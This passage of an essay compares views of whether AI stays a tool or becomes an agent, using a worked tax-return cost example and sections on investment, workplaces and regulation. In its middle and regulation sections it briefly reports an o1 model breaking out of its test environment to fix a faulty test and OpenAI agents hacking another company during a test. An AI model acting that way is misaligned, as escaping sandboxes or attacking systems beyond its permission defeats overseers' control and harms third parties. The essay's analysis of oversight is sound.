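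*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that gradual effects do not show that AI resembles past technologies. Narayanan partly allows for this in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), which says the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed makes that exception more important than it was in 2025. Narayanan also does not treat slow adoption as fixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan note that clinical trials would delay drugs discovered by AI, then ask how to make the trials faster.

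In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that LLMs are like print and markets, which let people use what others know, rather than individual minds in the making. A market price compresses facts about mines, factories and customers into one number, so a buyer can respond to those facts without knowing them. An LLM compresses what people have written, so someone who asks it for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Compression loses detail, so they expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones. They accept that some other machine might one day be an intelligent agent, but say that scaling LLMs will not produce one. Two of the four co-authors, Farrell and Shalizi, repeated the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*,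 where they warn that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar to it.

The comparison helps explain LLMs' broad knowledge and where they make mistakes, but it is a poor guide to what they can do. LLMs store what people have written, as a library does, but they can also prove theorems. RLVR rewards a model for correct answers, whether or not anyone has written them before. A model doesn't need goals of its own to work as an agent, because a harness can give it a goal, prompt it for the next step, carry out that step and repeat.

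Kokotajlo and the other *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to be mainly a tool only for a while. Their joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Until such systems exist, people keep doing whatever AI cannot, and that work sets the overall pace. At the time, the forecasters' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can build such a system entirely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the outside world, which takes time.

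Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to build highly capable AI that is not an agent. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available observations. The other uses those theories to answer questions, and gives probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system would pursue no goals and take no actions, but it could help scientists and guard against other AI. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the agent could proceed only if that chance was low enough. Bengio and his colleagues recommend this design but do not predict whether companies will build it.

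### Whether unreliable systems stay tools

A system without robust intelligence seems likely to remain a tool, since letting it act alone would be risky. The joint statement predicts that AI before strong AGI "will mostly function as a tool" because it will not be able to work alone for long. François Chollet, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, says AI cannot yet do any 2022 job from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate."

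However, people can delegate a task without delegating a whole job, and they have good reasons to do so. Gwern points out that a driver wants to reach a destination, not to receive excellent directions. Waiting for human approval also takes time, which is costly in fields such as automated trading. Gwern therefore expects businesses to choose agents unless they are considerably worse than tools, though regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay this.

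Companies have since behaved much as Gwern predicted. *Fortune* reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's best model had failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees on any task, so the company evidently did not wait for robust intelligence before selling agents.

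Training may also make models act more like agents than their developers intend. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. One case doesn't show how often this happens. But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions with their agents. People can delegate more to a system than is safe given the gaps in its abilities.

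### Whether capable systems must become agents

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what information to gather and how long to think. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as any tool. The evidence for this claim is mixed. LLMs got most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, without taking any actions, but RLVR and the ability to run programs later made them much more capable.

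Gwern's best evidence that human checks can become harmful comes from chess. For some years, a person could help a chess program a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, the human partners' mistakes, even misplaced clicks, increasingly decided games between such teams. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the plan may be to let the tool do the job itself.

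But an agent that can decline to act is as good as a tool only if it knows when to decline. Chess is also fast and has a clear winner, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few jobs depend as much on speed. In a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the narrow part that needs fast reactions and leave people in control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. If they are right, people would have little reason to hand over decisions that depend on such forecasts, even to better AI.

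As AI systems become more capable, people mostly give up checking individual steps, but they can still choose the goal. A passenger in a Waymo car, for example, chooses the destination without approving any of the turns.

### Preparing a company's tax return

Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone "correctly figure out a corporate tax return." Preparing a tax return is a good test because it combines written rules with judgement. The preparer has to decide, for example, whether work on a roof was a repair or an improvement, which can affect how quickly the company deducts the cost.

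Suppose an accountant charges $100 an hour and takes 20 hours to prepare a tax return, and 2% of her returns contain a serious mistake. In the United States, the penalty for carelessly underpaying tax is generally 20% of the shortfall, so underpaying by $100,000 costs $20,000 plus interest. Suppose also that an AI can draft the return for $50. The accountant takes eight hours to check the draft and, on average, another three to fix it, and 3% of the checked returns still contain a serious mistake. If the AI files its drafts unchecked, 20% of them contain a serious mistake.

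| Method | AI | Accountant | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant alone | – | $2,000 | $400 | $2,400 |
| AI drafts, accountant checks | $50 | $1,100 | $600 | $1,750 |
| AI files unchecked | $50 | – | $4,000 | $4,050 |

With these figures, the AI is worth using as a tool but not as an agent. It stops being worth using as a tool if checking takes more than 14.5 hours, which could happen if the accountant has to trace every number back to a receipt.

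If the AI improves, checking may stop being worthwhile. The check costs $800, and even a perfect one cannot save more than the expected cost of the mistakes in the draft. If fewer than 4% of drafts contain a $20,000 mistake, that expected cost is below $800, and the company should skip the check. If a mistake costs $200,000, the threshold is 0.4%. An AI could therefore be good enough to file a small firm's return alone but not a large one's. For the same reason, people let fairly weak systems, such as spam filters, act alone when mistakes do little harm.

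The next table applies each view's reasoning to the return, though most of the works behind these views don't discuss this case.

| View | What the AI does | Who checks it | When a full check costs too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Prepares returns within limits that people set | An accountant, through audits and alarms | Early, because approving every entry wastes much of the benefit |
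| Cultural technology | Applies the usual treatment to each item | An accountant who knows what is unusual about the company | For common items, where the model is most accurate |
| *AI 2027* | Drafts at first, and does the whole job after strong AGI | A person, until AI has proved trustworthy | Once the AI is more reliable than the checker |
| Bengio's proposal | Estimates the chance that each entry is right, and files nothing | A person, starting with the least certain entries | For entries that well-tested probabilities show to be safe |

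In each case the company bears the consequences of a mistake. One of its officers has to sign its US tax return under penalty of perjury, whether a person or software prepared it.

### Investment

Whether AI remains a tool also matters to investors. In the same example, if the accountant still has to check and repair the AI's draft, the company would pay at most $700 for the AI, because a higher price would bring the total above $2,400. If the AI could file the return alone and made no more serious mistakes than the accountant, the company would pay up to $2,000. An investor who pays a price based on AI replacing the accountant could lose money if it turns out to be only a good tool, even if customers are satisfied. Competition between AI companies could push prices far below either limit.

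Marcus thinks investors are making this mistake. In an October 2025 lecture that Buntz quotes, he said society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" that AGI is close. In November 2026 he wrote that AI was still not trustworthy enough for many uses, or profitable enough to justify the investment. The two complaints are related because customers will pay more for a system that needs less checking.

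Announcements of AGI give investors little help. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*), which describes a worker more than a tool. In spring 2026 Greg Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there". On 3 September, as OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had contractual consequences and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

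A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term", according to a blog post, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). The two men's remarks differ more in tone than in substance, since Siegler reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". A company choosing software for its tax return would learn much more from the error rate and the time needed for checking than from the term AGI.

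### Workplace planning

Narayanan told AI researchers in July 2026 that their careers depend on which view they hold. Someone who expects AI to replace all human work within a few years might try to get rich first. Someone who expects AI to amplify what people can do should build skills that complement it. He argues that people who pursue money and turn out to be wrong will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to learn. But the two choices overlap, because skills in using AI also pay well in the years before any replacement.

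Employers can influence the outcome too. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that technology can develop in different directions and that too much AI research aims only at automation. An accounting firm could have AI prepare returns for people to check, or have people prepare them and use AI to look for mistakes. The second arrangement saves less time but keeps the accountants in practice.

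People who stop doing a job may lose the ability to check it, as some drivers do when they rely on satellite navigation. Junior accountants learn to recognise a suspicious return by preparing ordinary ones. A firm may not need that skill for long if *AI 2027* is right, but it could be short of competent checkers in ten years if Narayanan is right. Having trainees prepare some returns themselves would guard against that shortage at little cost.

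Firms should also measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, as Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues have proposed, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Suppose two systems each get 95% of tax return entries right, but one's errors are always on foreign income and the other's are random. The first is more useful because an accountant only has to check its foreign items, whereas she has to check every entry from the second.

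### Regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate AI mainly where people use it. They cite driverless cars, where the threat of losing a licence helped discipline companies. Cruise lost its licence, which they think was a big part of why it fell behind Waymo. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, which would give the companies a reason to prevent mistakes that otherwise harm only other people.

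Rules about use could come too late if the main danger arises inside an AI company before it releases anything, as the *AI 2027* forecasters fear. The US government reviewed OpenAI's Astra before release, but the review was voluntary and did not amount to approval, and Europe had no check before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Kapoor and Narayanan moved somewhat towards the forecasters' position after OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a test, writing that they had paid too little attention in their original essay to risks during development and evaluation.

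Farrell and colleagues are more concerned with power and money. Earlier technologies led to new institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, but creating them took sustained political effort. They expect a similar struggle over LLMs, partly because the companies that own the models profit from getting other people's writing cheaply.

Regulators also need to consider autonomy separately from capability. A mediocre agent with access to a company's bank account can do damage that a brilliant system limited to answering questions cannot do directly. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would not cover the mediocre agent.

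### Where the two sides agree

The joint statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both sides thought that AI might match or beat experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, but that in 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight to Paris, but would not accidentally book one to London.

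They were right about ARC-AGI-3, which AI solved in 2026. They were probably too cautious in expecting that AI would still not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. By October 2026, OpenAI's models were already finding new results with little guidance, at least in mathematics.

Neither side would give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and both want developers to disclose their safety measures, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that secret, rapid self-improvement would be dangerous.

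The two sides disagree about how long AI will remain unreliable. *AI 2027* predicts that developers will fix the remaining flaws, probably within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer, and think people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The disagreement makes little difference to a company preparing its next tax return, because both sides expect AI to be useful where a person can reasonably check the work.
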